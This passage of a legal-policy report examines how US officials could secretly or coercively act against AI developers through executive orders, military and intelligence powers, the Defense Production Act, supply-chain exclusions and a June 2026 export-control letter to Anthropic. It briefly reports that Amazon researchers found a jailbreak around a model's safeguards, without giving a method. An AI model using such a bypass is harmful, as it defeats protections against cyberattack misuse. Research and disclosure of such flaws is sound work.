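Some of these limits come from an executive order, which a President may be able to waive in secret. In December 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who had read secret Justice Department opinions, told the Senate that the department's lawyers did not think an executive order could bind a President. In their view, a President who departed from an order had modified or waived it and did not have to publish a new one. On that view, a President could secretly let the CIA search an AI developer's offices without violating the order.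 The 1947 ban, the surveillance statutes and the Fourth Amendment would still be legal obstacles.

### The armed forces

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to "execute the laws" unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorizes it. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. The act originally named only the Army. Congress added the Air Force in 1956 and the Navy, Marine Corps and Space Force in 2021. The act does not cover the Coast Guard, or National Guard troops under a governor's command. A related statute requires the Pentagon to bar its personnel from taking a direct part in searches, seizures and arrests, though the military may share information and equipment with the police.

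If soldiers raided a developer's office to enforce an export control order, they would clearly be executing the laws. Case C is less clear. Soldiers who secretly ruined a lawful company's cooling system would not be enforcing any law, so a literal reader could conclude that the act did not apply. The *Youngstown* ruling would still be an obstacle.

In October 2001, Justice Department lawyers advised in a secret memorandum that the Posse Comitatus Act did not forbid military operations against terrorists inside the United States, because such operations had a military purpose and were not police work. In 2008 the department cautioned officials against relying on the memorandum, and in 2009 it published the text. Lawyers who considered a dangerous AI model a military threat could reason the same way, and the public might again not learn of their advice for years.

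The main exception to the Posse Comitatus Act is the Insurrection Act (10 U.S.C. §§ 251–255). It lets a President use troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection. The President may also act without a request if, for example, "unlawful obstructions" or "combinations" make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or if a conspiracy obstructs the execution of federal law. This language is broad enough that a President might try to apply it to executives who refused to shut down a model. The Supreme Court held in *Martin v. Mott* (1827) that only the President could decide whether to call out the militia in an emergency, and courts have been reluctant to second-guess such decisions since.

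A President who uses the Insurrection Act must immediately issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse and go home within a limited time. President George H. W. Bush issued one during the Los Angeles riots of 1992. Because people must hear the order to obey it, the act is a poor basis for a wholly secret operation. However, the proclamation need not list what the troops will do. If a President had already sent soldiers into a city because of riots, a small team could enter a data center there without any further announcement. The act also does not require a report to Congress.

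These restrictions work best when people can see the soldiers. In September 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by using troops in Los Angeles during protests over immigration raids, and the government appealed. California could bring that case because the troops were on the streets, but it would have had much more trouble suing over a few military programmers whom nobody had noticed.

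### What the intelligence committees must hear

Section 3091 of the U.S. Code makes the President responsible for keeping the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of the country's intelligence activities, including any "significant anticipated" activity. Section 3092, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, places a similar duty on the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of all departments and agencies involved in intelligence activities. This duty also covers work done on an agency's behalf, so an agency cannot avoid it by hiring a contractor.

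Neither duty is limited to activities abroad. If the CIA broke its domestic ban and sabotaged a data center in Virginia for purely domestic reasons, the sabotage would not be a covert action, so section 3092, which covers intelligence activities "other than a covert action," could apply. The better view is that the CIA would have to report the sabotage, even if it argued that wrecking a cooling system is not intelligence work. Section 3091 treats covert action as one kind of intelligence activity, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence stressed that the term was not limited to covert action. An activity can therefore count even if its purpose is to change events instead of collecting information.

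The agency would have to report a secret attack on an American company in advance only if the attack was "significant." The committee wrote that in practice this meant important new programs and specific activities with "major foreign policy implications," which such an attack might not have.

ODNI's *Congressional Notification*, a 2017 directive usually called Intelligence Community Directive 112, is broader. Its examples of significant anticipated activities include those likely to have a major impact on foreign policy or national security interests, new collection techniques that depart significantly from past practice, and significant activities that the President or the National Security Council has specifically directed. As a matter of policy, agencies must also report activities likely to have significant effects on the civil liberties or privacy of United States persons. Under the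 directive, officials who are unsure whether to report an activity should report it.

The first time an intelligence agency secretly copied an American developer's weights, the operation would probably meet several of these criteria. The technique would be new, the target would be a United States person, and the agency might be acting on a presidential order. If the agency relied on an unusual legal theory, its general counsel would also have to notify the committees, because the general counsel must report in writing any significant interpretation of the Constitution or federal law that affects the agency's activities. But the notice isn't due until 30 days after the agency begins acting on the interpretation, and by then the weights might already be on a government server.

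The general duty is much looser than the rules for covert action:

| | Covert action | Other intelligence activities |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The President must sign or otherwise issue a finding | No presidential signature |
| Written reasons | The finding must record that the action is necessary for foreign policy objectives and important to national security | No written determination before the activity |
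| Time of notice | Before the action starts, with exceptions | "Currently," with no fixed moment before the start |
| Who decides whether to report | The President must report every finding | The agency's head judges whether the activity warrants written notice |
| Spending | No money without a finding | No matching ban |

Under the directive's main deadline, an agency has 14 days to send a written notice, but the 14 days begin only when its head, or someone the head has chosen, makes a "final determination" that the activity should be reported. If the head takes two months to decide, the agency can still meet the deadline, even if the operation has already ended.

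Congress restricts spending on other intelligence activities differently. Under section 3094 of the U.S. Code, an agency may generally spend appropriated money only on activities that Congress has specifically authorized. It may move money to a higher-priority activity if it notifies the appropriate committees and the change meets an emergent need, improves effectiveness or increases efficiency. An agency that already had money for a broad cyber program might not need to move any.

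Agencies may also withhold some details, because both section 3092 and the covert action statute allow "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters." The committee meant the last phrase to cover matters such as the operational details of military deployments and extraordinarily delicate diplomatic contacts, and did not mention operations against Americans.

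In practice, the full committees may not hear of the most sensitive activities. DeVine describes oral briefings for the "Gang of Four," the chair and senior minority-party member of each committee. No statute or committee rule provides for these briefings, but the committees have reportedly accepted them. Unlike restricted findings, the briefings have no 180-day review.

A stricter rule requires the President to ensure that the committees hear promptly of any illegal intelligence activity and any steps to correct it. The Senate committee wrote that this covered probable violations of the Constitution, statutes or executive orders, and it removed an earlier qualification about timing to make the obligation firmer. But it also accepted that the President might need time to investigate whether a violation had occurred. The rule gives Congress little help when officials believe they are acting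 lawfully. If the President claims to have waived part of Executive Order 12333, for example, officials may say that no violation occurred.

### Departments outside the duty

A department that does no intelligence work does not have to report to the intelligence committees under section 3092. The Commerce Department, for example, is not on the order's list of intelligence agencies, although the President could add part of it. If Commerce officials secretly told a developer to restrict a model, as in case A, they would be regulating the company, and section 3092 would normally not apply. If the CIA had secretly helped plan Commerce's instruction, it might have to report its own part.

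The FBI's intelligence elements belong to the intelligence community, but the rest of the bureau does not. When agents removed web shells from private servers in 2021 under a criminal warrant, they were doing police work, and a much more damaging operation could be classified the same way. Executive Order 12333 also does not restrict authorized law enforcement. The FBI's choice between a counterintelligence investigation and a criminal one can therefore affect which legislators hear about an operation.

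Other committees could ask questions. DeVine counts ten that share oversight of intelligence, including the Judiciary, Armed Services and Homeland Security committees of both chambers. But section 3092 does not require reports to them, and they may not know what to ask. Even when an intelligence agency must report, the directive requires it to consult the Justice Department first if the information relates to a criminal investigation.

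White House staff, whose role in the Iran-Contra affair helped shape the covert action statute, are a harder case. Section 3092 covers any government "entity" involved in intelligence activities, and section 3091 puts the duty on the President personally. But if aides hired private hackers to ruin an American company's training run, they could argue that they were addressing a public safety problem, not doing intelligence work. No definition in the statute clearly defeats this argument, and the aides would be the first to decide whether it was right.

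### Military operations on American networks

The armed forces have separate rules for reporting cyber operations, under which notices go to the defense committees (the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers). The rule with the shortest deadline, section 395 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Defense to give written notice of a "sensitive military cyber operation" within 48 hours after it occurs. It covers offensive and defensive operations.

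An operation qualifies as sensitive only if the military wants to affect another country, that country's forces or a foreign terrorist group through cyberspace, and the United States is not in open hostilities with that target. The operation must also carry at least a medium level of certain risks, such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection, unless the Secretary decides to treat it as sensitive anyway.

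Whether section 395 applies depends on whom an operation is meant to affect, not on where the computers are. It could apply if US Cyber Command corrupted a model on a server in Virginia because a foreign army relied on it. If Cyber Command corrupted the same model to stop American criminals from using it, section 395 would not apply, however much damage the operation did.

Section 396 has no such test. It requires written notice within 48 hours after the military uses a cyber capability as a weapon, if a military department has reviewed the capability and approved it for that use under international law. On its face, this covers the use of an approved cyber weapon on a network in Ohio. But if programmers wrote a new tool for the operation and no military department had approved it as a weapon, section 396 would not require this notice. Officials might also argue that a program that quietly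 altered a few files was not a weapon.

The quarterly briefing requirement under section 394 of the U.S. Code is the broadest rule and the slowest. It has no exemption for operations on American networks, but an operation against a developer in early January might not come up in a briefing until April or later. The requirement would not cover physical sabotage.

The intelligence committees might not receive any of these notices. DeVine suggests that Congress consider whether those committees learn enough about sensitive military cyber operations that the Armed Services committees oversee. A few legislators sit on both kinds of committee, which helps, but a briefing on three months of operations worldwide may include little about an operation against a single server in Virginia.

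### Informants and hidden influence

A rule in Executive Order 12333 closely fits case E. It bars anyone acting for an intelligence agency from joining or taking part in an organization in the United States without telling the organization's appropriate officials about the connection to the agency, unless the agency follows procedures approved by the Attorney General. The agency's head or a designee must also find that the secret participation is essential to a lawful purpose. The Pentagon's 1982 procedures defined "organization" to include corporations, so the rule would cover an engineer who secretly reported to military intelligence from inside an AI laboratory.

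Agencies may not use such participation to influence what the organization or its members do, with two exceptions. They may do so in groups that consist mainly of foreigners and probably act for a foreign power, and people acting on behalf of the FBI may do so "in the course of a lawful investigation." The CIA therefore could not place someone on a developer's staff to argue against releasing a model. The FBI might be able to, if the effort were part of a lawful investigation.

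That condition is easier to meet than it may sound. Since 2008, Justice Department guidelines have let agents open an "assessment," a preliminary inquiry, and use informants in it without any particular factual basis for suspecting a crime. Agents still need an authorized purpose, such as preventing crime or protecting national security. Concern that foreign spies might target an AI laboratory would probably be enough to open an assessment, but it would be a weak justification for trying to change the laboratory's research plans.

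Officials also have growing reasons to deal with these companies openly. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum directed the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with leading AI companies, and directed agencies to guard advanced models and data centers from foreign adversaries. An FBI agent who visits a laboratory and shows a badge is not participating secretly, but the agent may meet an employee who is willing to talk privately later.

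The FBI's exception matters because the bureau has run secret domestic programs before. Between 1956 and 1971, it used a set of programs called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program," to disrupt groups it considered dangerous. It began with the Communist Party and later targeted the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, Black activist groups and the student left. The Church Committee called the programs "covert action programs against American citizens," although they would meet the current statute's definition only if they aimed at conditions abroad.

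Field offices proposed 3,247 actions, and headquarters approved 2,370. The committee found that 233 of the 295 actions authorized against Black nationalist groups targeted the Black Panther Party. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and friendships, gave damaging stories to friendly reporters, and falsely labeled loyal members as informants. In 1970 they wrote anonymously to a faculty committee considering the case of Morris Starsky, a socialist who taught philosophy at Arizona State University. Headquarters often approved an action on condition that nobody could trace it to the FBI. A campaign against an AI researcher could use much the same methods, such as an anonymous complaint to an employer or a leak about a pending visa.

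COINTELPRO became public because burglars broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and sent stolen files to reporters and members of Congress. One document bore the program's name. FBI Director J. Edgar Hoover ended the programs the next month, and NBC reporter Carl Stern later sued to obtain more records. The targets had often suspected the FBI, but they could rarely prove that it had written a particular letter.

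Today the FBI would probably have to report a program like COINTELPRO to the intelligence committees if the bureau's intelligence branches ran it, and the effect on Americans' civil liberties would be a strong reason to do so. It might never have to report a single informant in an AI laboratory. Telling Congress about a program would not necessarily stop it. Hoover's staff prepared papers describing parts of COINTELPRO for his closed appearances before a House appropriations subcommittee, so some legislators may have known about it for years before the burglary.

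## Emergency, production and procurement laws that allow orders to companies

Several statutes let officials give orders to AI companies, so they may not need informants or a break-in to get what they want. These statutes are a likely legal basis for the secret compulsion in case D and, less often, for the confidential order in case A. They also put a President in a much stronger position than Truman's in *Youngstown*, as long as officials meet the conditions Congress set.

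These laws require little publicity. A President who relies on emergency powers must publish a declaration, but officials can then usually write to individual companies without publishing the letters. The Defense Production Act, which gives the government its broadest power to order a company to do work, does not require a declaration.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the President direct private industry for the national defense. Most of the act's power to compel companies is in Title I. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes the routine use of Title I from its largely untested parts.

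The government routinely uses the Defense Production Act to issue priority orders, which require a company to perform a government contract before its other work. A developer short of computing capacity would have to run the Pentagon's requests ahead of other customers' requests, but it would supply the same product. Rozenshtein calls this power the act's workhorse and considers it well established.

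Title I of the Defense Production Act also lets the government force a company to accept a contract, and lets it "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the President thinks necessary or appropriate. Officials used the act to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has documented that officials have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s, so its limits remain unclear.

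The Defense Production Act gives these powers to the President. Executive Order 13603, issued in 2012, delegates most of them to cabinet secretaries. The Commerce Department is responsible for most industrial goods and services. The Secretary of Defense must determine in writing that a military program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense, but one determination can cover a whole program and need not name any company. A contracting officer can then give a particular order a priority rating. An official far below the President could therefore decide that a developer must put its other customers second.

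The act defines "national defense" broadly, to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military production. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition on all of Title I, but 50 U.S.C. § 4511(b) requires them only for control of the civilian market.

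Congress does not receive advance notice of a Title I order. An interagency committee reports on the use of Title I. The committees responsible for the act are House Financial Services and Senate Banking, not the intelligence committees. By contrast, the government must normally notify those two committees in writing before it guarantees loans totaling more than $50 million under Title III, which covers financial help to industry.

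Officials must publish regulations issued under the act, but they don't have to publish individual orders. Title I doesn't forbid companies to discuss the orders they receive. To keep an order secret, the government would have to rely on a nondisclosure agreement or on classification, which mainly binds people who have accepted a security clearance. Many developers already have cleared staff for defense work, so a classified contract with a priority rating could be known to only a small group.

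A company with public shareholders would also have to consider securities law, but 15 U.S.C. § 78m(b)(3) relieves it of certain federal bookkeeping duties if the head of a national security agency directs it in writing, under presidential authority, to cooperate on a national security matter. The agency must send the intelligence committees a summary of such directives each October. The provision does not remove every duty to inform investors, but it shows that Congress has long expected some companies to do secret work for the government.

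A company can challenge an order in court after receiving it, but refusing to comply in the meantime is risky. Willfully disobeying Title I carries up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the act applies to AI, expected a company in Anthropic's position to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes grant one within days.

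**Demands for information.** Title VII of the act lets the government require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony. In 2023 President Biden used this authority to make AI companies report on training runs, safety tests and model weights, under an executive order that President Trump later rescinded. Officials might try to use it to obtain the weights themselves, as in case B, by calling the files records or property open to inspection. That would stretch the authority, which exists to help administer the act and study the industrial base, and inspecting weights is different from keeping a working copy. The act's confidentiality rule restricts officials from publishing sensitive information that a company hands over, but it does not stop the company from revealing the demand.

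Most of these powers lapse unless Congress keeps extending them. The act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it that November until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A later extension ran to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft of part of a stopgap spending law, would move the date to December 11, 2026. The stopgap became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

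The administration was still relying on the act in late October, when CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) described plans to use it to increase fuel production. Unless Congress acts again, Title I and the power to demand information will lapse on December 11. Four sections do not expire, but none lets officials make a company accept government work.

### The threat against Anthropic

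In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic's contract did not allow the military to use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. On February 24 Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. He warned that the government could otherwise use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology.

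Rozenshtein argued the next day that the legality of such an order would depend on what it demanded. The Pentagon might want the existing Claude without the contractual limits, or it might want Anthropic to retrain the model so that it no longer resisted certain tasks.

If the government demanded only new terms, it could argue that the product was unchanged because the weights and abilities would be the same. It could also cite the broad language on allocation, which lets the President set conditions. Anthropic could reply that its usage limits are part of the service and that it sells no version of Claude without them. Each side could cite Commerce's regulations, which normally let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, but allow Commerce to direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government,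 while Bullock did not consider either side's argument "a slam dunk."

Retraining would be harder to justify because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies believe they can force companies to accept contracts for things the companies do not ordinarily make. Baker replies that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to allow this, and the regulations normally let a company refuse to supply an item it does not sell. The government's best textual argument is that the act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology.

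The closest precedent Rozenshtein found was the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, concluding that the FBI was asking for authority Congress had chosen not to give. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that fills gaps in courts' procedures, so an order under the Defense Production Act would have a firmer basis. Forced retraining could also raise a free speech question if courts treat choices about a model's training as editorial judgments, which is unsettled.

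Under this distinction, the government in case D could probably make a developer run an existing model for an intelligence agency before serving other customers. It would have a weaker argument for making the developer's engineers build a version for secret surveillance. If the developer had only ever sold access to a model on its own servers, demanding the weights would be more like demanding a new product, although Rozenshtein does not discuss that demand.

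But the government may never have to defend its position. Rozenshtein wrote that Hegseth needed only a threat credible enough to change the company's behavior, and that the legal uncertainty "may itself be the point." Baker had similarly observed that potential authority under the act can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation without invoking the law." By then, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

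*The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example* (2026), an article by the Center for American Progress, a liberal advocacy group, reports that on February 25 the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin about their use of Claude, in connection with a possible "supply chain risk" label for Anthropic. Such an inquiry can worry a developer's customers before any official signs a determination. The article and Rozenshtein both point out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic's technology as a danger to the military and the other as essential.

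A company has some legal protection from government threats. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties to punish or suppress speech they dislike. A developer could invoke that rule if officials threatened it for criticizing them, but one that gives in has little reason to sue. If it signs a revised contract in private, there may be no order for a judge to review and no Title I action to report to Congress.

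### Excluding a supplier

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26. The next day Hegseth publicly directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws that let agencies exclude suppliers, and did not force Anthropic to supply Claude.

The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, protects sensitive military and intelligence systems. Just Security, a national security law site, describes it as a tailored power to override normal contracting rules. Before a supplier can be excluded, senior procurement and technology officials must make a recommendation based on an intelligence assessment. The Secretary of Defense or another authorized official must then determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.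 The official must also notify congressional committees before using the power, but the notice may be classified.

On paper, Congress therefore gets firmer advance notice of such an exclusion than of a covert action, which a President may sometimes report late. The public and the company may get much less. If the official finds that disclosure would endanger national security more than secrecy would, the Pentagon may withhold its reasons and tell other parties only what they need to know to carry out the exclusion. In that case, a developer might notice only that defense contractors had stopped buying its model.

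When officials limit disclosure in this way, the law bars review of their action "in a bid protest" or "in any Federal court." An analysis in Lawfare, another national security law publication, argues that this bar may protect only the decision to withhold information, not the finding of risk. It also identifies several ways Anthropic could get to court even if the bar is read more broadly. A company that does not know it has been excluded could not use any of them.

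The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon. An agency must normally tell a supplier about a proposed exclusion and give it 30 days to respond. Everyone must keep that notice confidential until the agency decides. The agency must also notify Congress before acting, but in an urgent case it may act first and give both notices later. The supplier has 60 days after notice of the exclusion to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review it. Judges can examine classified evidence that the supplier never sees.

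Neither law requires a developer to do anything. But exclusion from government work can put great pressure on a company, and officials can use the prospect of it to obtain concessions they might not be able to compel.

In Anthropic's case, the public announcement on February 27 came before the formal paperwork. Hegseth made his written determination on March 3 and the company received notice by email on March 4, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from the court's opinion. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic did not receive the determination itself until March 19, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). A law firm's account on the legal site Chambers says that when a California judge blocked the measures in March, the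 record suggested that officials wrote their entire justification after the announcement.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27 on all but one of its claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) said of the evidence behind the government's actions, "The record is slim." Lin found that the designation under section 3252 was unconstitutional retaliation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the decision gave too little weight to the military's need for certainty when a key supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

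The D.C. Circuit took a different view of the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the exclusion two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), traced the Pentagon's decision to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual prohibitions.

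The judges disagreed about whether a "supply chain risk" requires hostile intent. Section 3252 refers to what an "adversary" might do, but the 2018 law refers to "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read "manipulate" to include skillfully controlling something, even openly and with good motives. It concluded that the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it," as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

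Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion by deceptive means. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier 2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The dissent better explains the law's purpose, but the majority's reading now gives agencies considerable leverage. If a developer openly enforces limits on how the government may use its model, an agency could call those limits a security risk.

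On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the Pentagon skipped the required notice and chance to respond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. For now, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, although Anthropic has a judgment against the designation under the older law.

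The public could follow this dispute because Hegseth and Trump announced their decisions and Anthropic chose to fight. Neither procurement law required the announcement.

### Powers that depend on a declared emergency

Some powers become available only after the President declares a national emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires the President to send the declaration to Congress immediately and publish it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The President must also identify the statutes that officials will use, in the declaration or in another published order. A secret declaration therefore cannot activate these powers.

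The act requires less once an emergency is in force. The President must promptly send Congress any "significant orders," and agencies must send their rules and regulations, but both may do so "under means to assure confidentiality where appropriate." A letter from an agency to one company is not obviously a presidential order or a rule, so Congress might not receive it. The President must also report emergency spending every six months.

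An emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it, and Presidents have kept dozens in force at once. In 2019, for example, President Trump declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' role in information and communications technology. Officials could act against an AI company without a new announcement if an existing declaration covered the threat they had in mind and cited the statute they relied on.

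A House bill, H.R. 7688, would let the President use Title I of the Defense Production Act only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, and in June Representative Warren Davidson offered it as an amendment to the annual defense bill (*Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The public would then know that an emergency existed, but not necessarily which companies had received orders.

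**Emergency economic powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. To use it, the President must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Officials may then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and demand records about those transactions.

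The law requires a foreign interest, so it is a poor basis for purely domestic orders. Officials might use it to stop an American developer from selling model access to customers in a hostile country, because those customers have an interest in the service they buy. It would be much harder to use against a model offered only to American hospitals. If the developer had foreign investors, the government might argue that their stake is a foreign interest, but owning shares in a company is not the same as owning its models.

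The law also does not allow the President to regulate the import or export of "informational materials," such as publications and films. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception to block restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational too, but the exception does not protect material subject to certain export controls.

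Congress gave itself more notice here than under the Defense Production Act. The President must consult it beforehand "in every possible instance," report immediately when he uses the powers, and report again at least every six months. The immediate report must explain the threat, the planned actions and any foreign countries they concern. In practice, Presidents usually report when they declare an emergency or expand a program, while Treasury and Commerce apply the restrictions to individual companies. A confidential letter to one company might therefore reach Congress only as part of a later summary.

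The Treasury may also freeze property while it investigates a possible violation. In 2006 it did this to KindHearts, an Ohio charity it suspected of supporting Hamas. A federal judge ruled in 2009 that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant and had not given KindHearts adequate notice or a meaningful chance to respond. That ruling would help an American developer facing a similar freeze, but it does not bind other courts, and it came more than three years after KindHearts lost access to its money.

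### Closing or taking over communications facilities

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, now 47 U.S.C. § 606, lets the President close communications facilities or place them under a government department's control. The President can use this power over radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency. Wire communication facilities are more important to an AI company, and the President can use the power over them only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States."

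A data center may not count as a wire communication facility. The act's definition covers transmission by cable and the equipment and services "incidental to such transmission." The cables and network switches that connect a data center to its customers would fit. The processors that train a model do not transmit messages for anyone, so officials would have to stretch the definition to seize them. Cutting the connections would stop outside customers from using a model, but staff inside the building could keep running it.

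The President must issue a proclamation, which is by nature public, before using section 706. But the section does not require the government to publish its order to a particular network company, notify Congress of it or give the company a hearing first. Owners are entitled to just compensation for the use of their facilities and can sue if they think the government has paid too little. They could also ask a judge to decide whether the section covers their equipment. Judges would probably be reluctant to question whether a threat of war existed, as they have been with presidential decisions to call out troops.

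### How quietly officials could act

Most of these laws give the recipient of an order some way into court. They differ much more in what anyone else would learn.

| Power | Who decides | When Congress is told | What officials must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | The President, cabinet secretaries or officials below them | Afterward, in reports on the use of Title I | No individual orders |
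| Emergency economic powers | The President, then usually the Treasury or Commerce | Beforehand if possible, immediately after use and every six months | The emergency declaration and the powers in use |
| Section 706 | The President | No notice required by the section itself | The proclamation |
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Secretary of Defense or another senior Pentagon official | Before the exclusion | Nothing |
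| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The head of the agency | Before the exclusion, or later if urgent | Nothing |

None of these laws is a natural basis for the order in case A to withdraw or restrict a model. The government could use the emergency economic powers to cut off some foreign customers. It could use Section 706 to disconnect a data center, but only after a proclamation of war or a threat of war. Under the supply chain laws, it could remove a model from government systems and contractors' government work, but other customers could keep using it. Export control law, which the Commerce Department used when it wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, suits a confidential restriction better.

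The Defense Production Act exists to increase supply for defense, so it would be an awkward way to shut down a model that officials considered dangerous. Officials could get a similar result by giving government work priority use of so much computing capacity that the developer had to suspend its public service. Customers might see only a notice about high demand. If the real aim was to keep the model from the public, the developer could argue that officials had misused the priority power to control the civilian market without the required findings. It would have to make that argument in court, and the existence of the lawsuit would probably become public.

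The Defense Production Act suits case D much better. Suppose the Pentagon places a classified priority order for half of a developer's computing capacity and pays the normal price. The legal basis is strong, a contracting officer can sign the order, and nobody has to tell Congress beforehand. If the work is for an intelligence agency, that agency might have to tell the intelligence committees about its own activity, but only if it judged the activity significant. The developer's other customers would get slower service without knowing why.

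The government would be in a weaker position if it also wanted the developer to retrain the model. An engineer without a security clearance could refuse the work or describe it to a reporter, and the act itself would not forbid the disclosure. Officials would therefore have good reason to seek the company's agreement first and mention the act only as an alternative. They tried this with Anthropic in February 2026, but the company refused, and its refusal became public within days. A developer that agreed could sign a classified contract, and its cleared staff would then be legally required to keep the details secret.

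## The June 2026 export control letter to Anthropic

Export control law lets the Commerce Department restrict one company's model by private letter, which none of the emergency or procurement powers does well. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The letter is the closest real example of case A, the confidential order to withdraw or restrict a model, although it stayed confidential for only a few hours.

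### From a phone call to a shutdown

The models, which Anthropic had released on June 9, were versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to find flaws in software before attackers did. Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems that blocked requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack.

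Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

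The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without details. An official complained in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Anthropic had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

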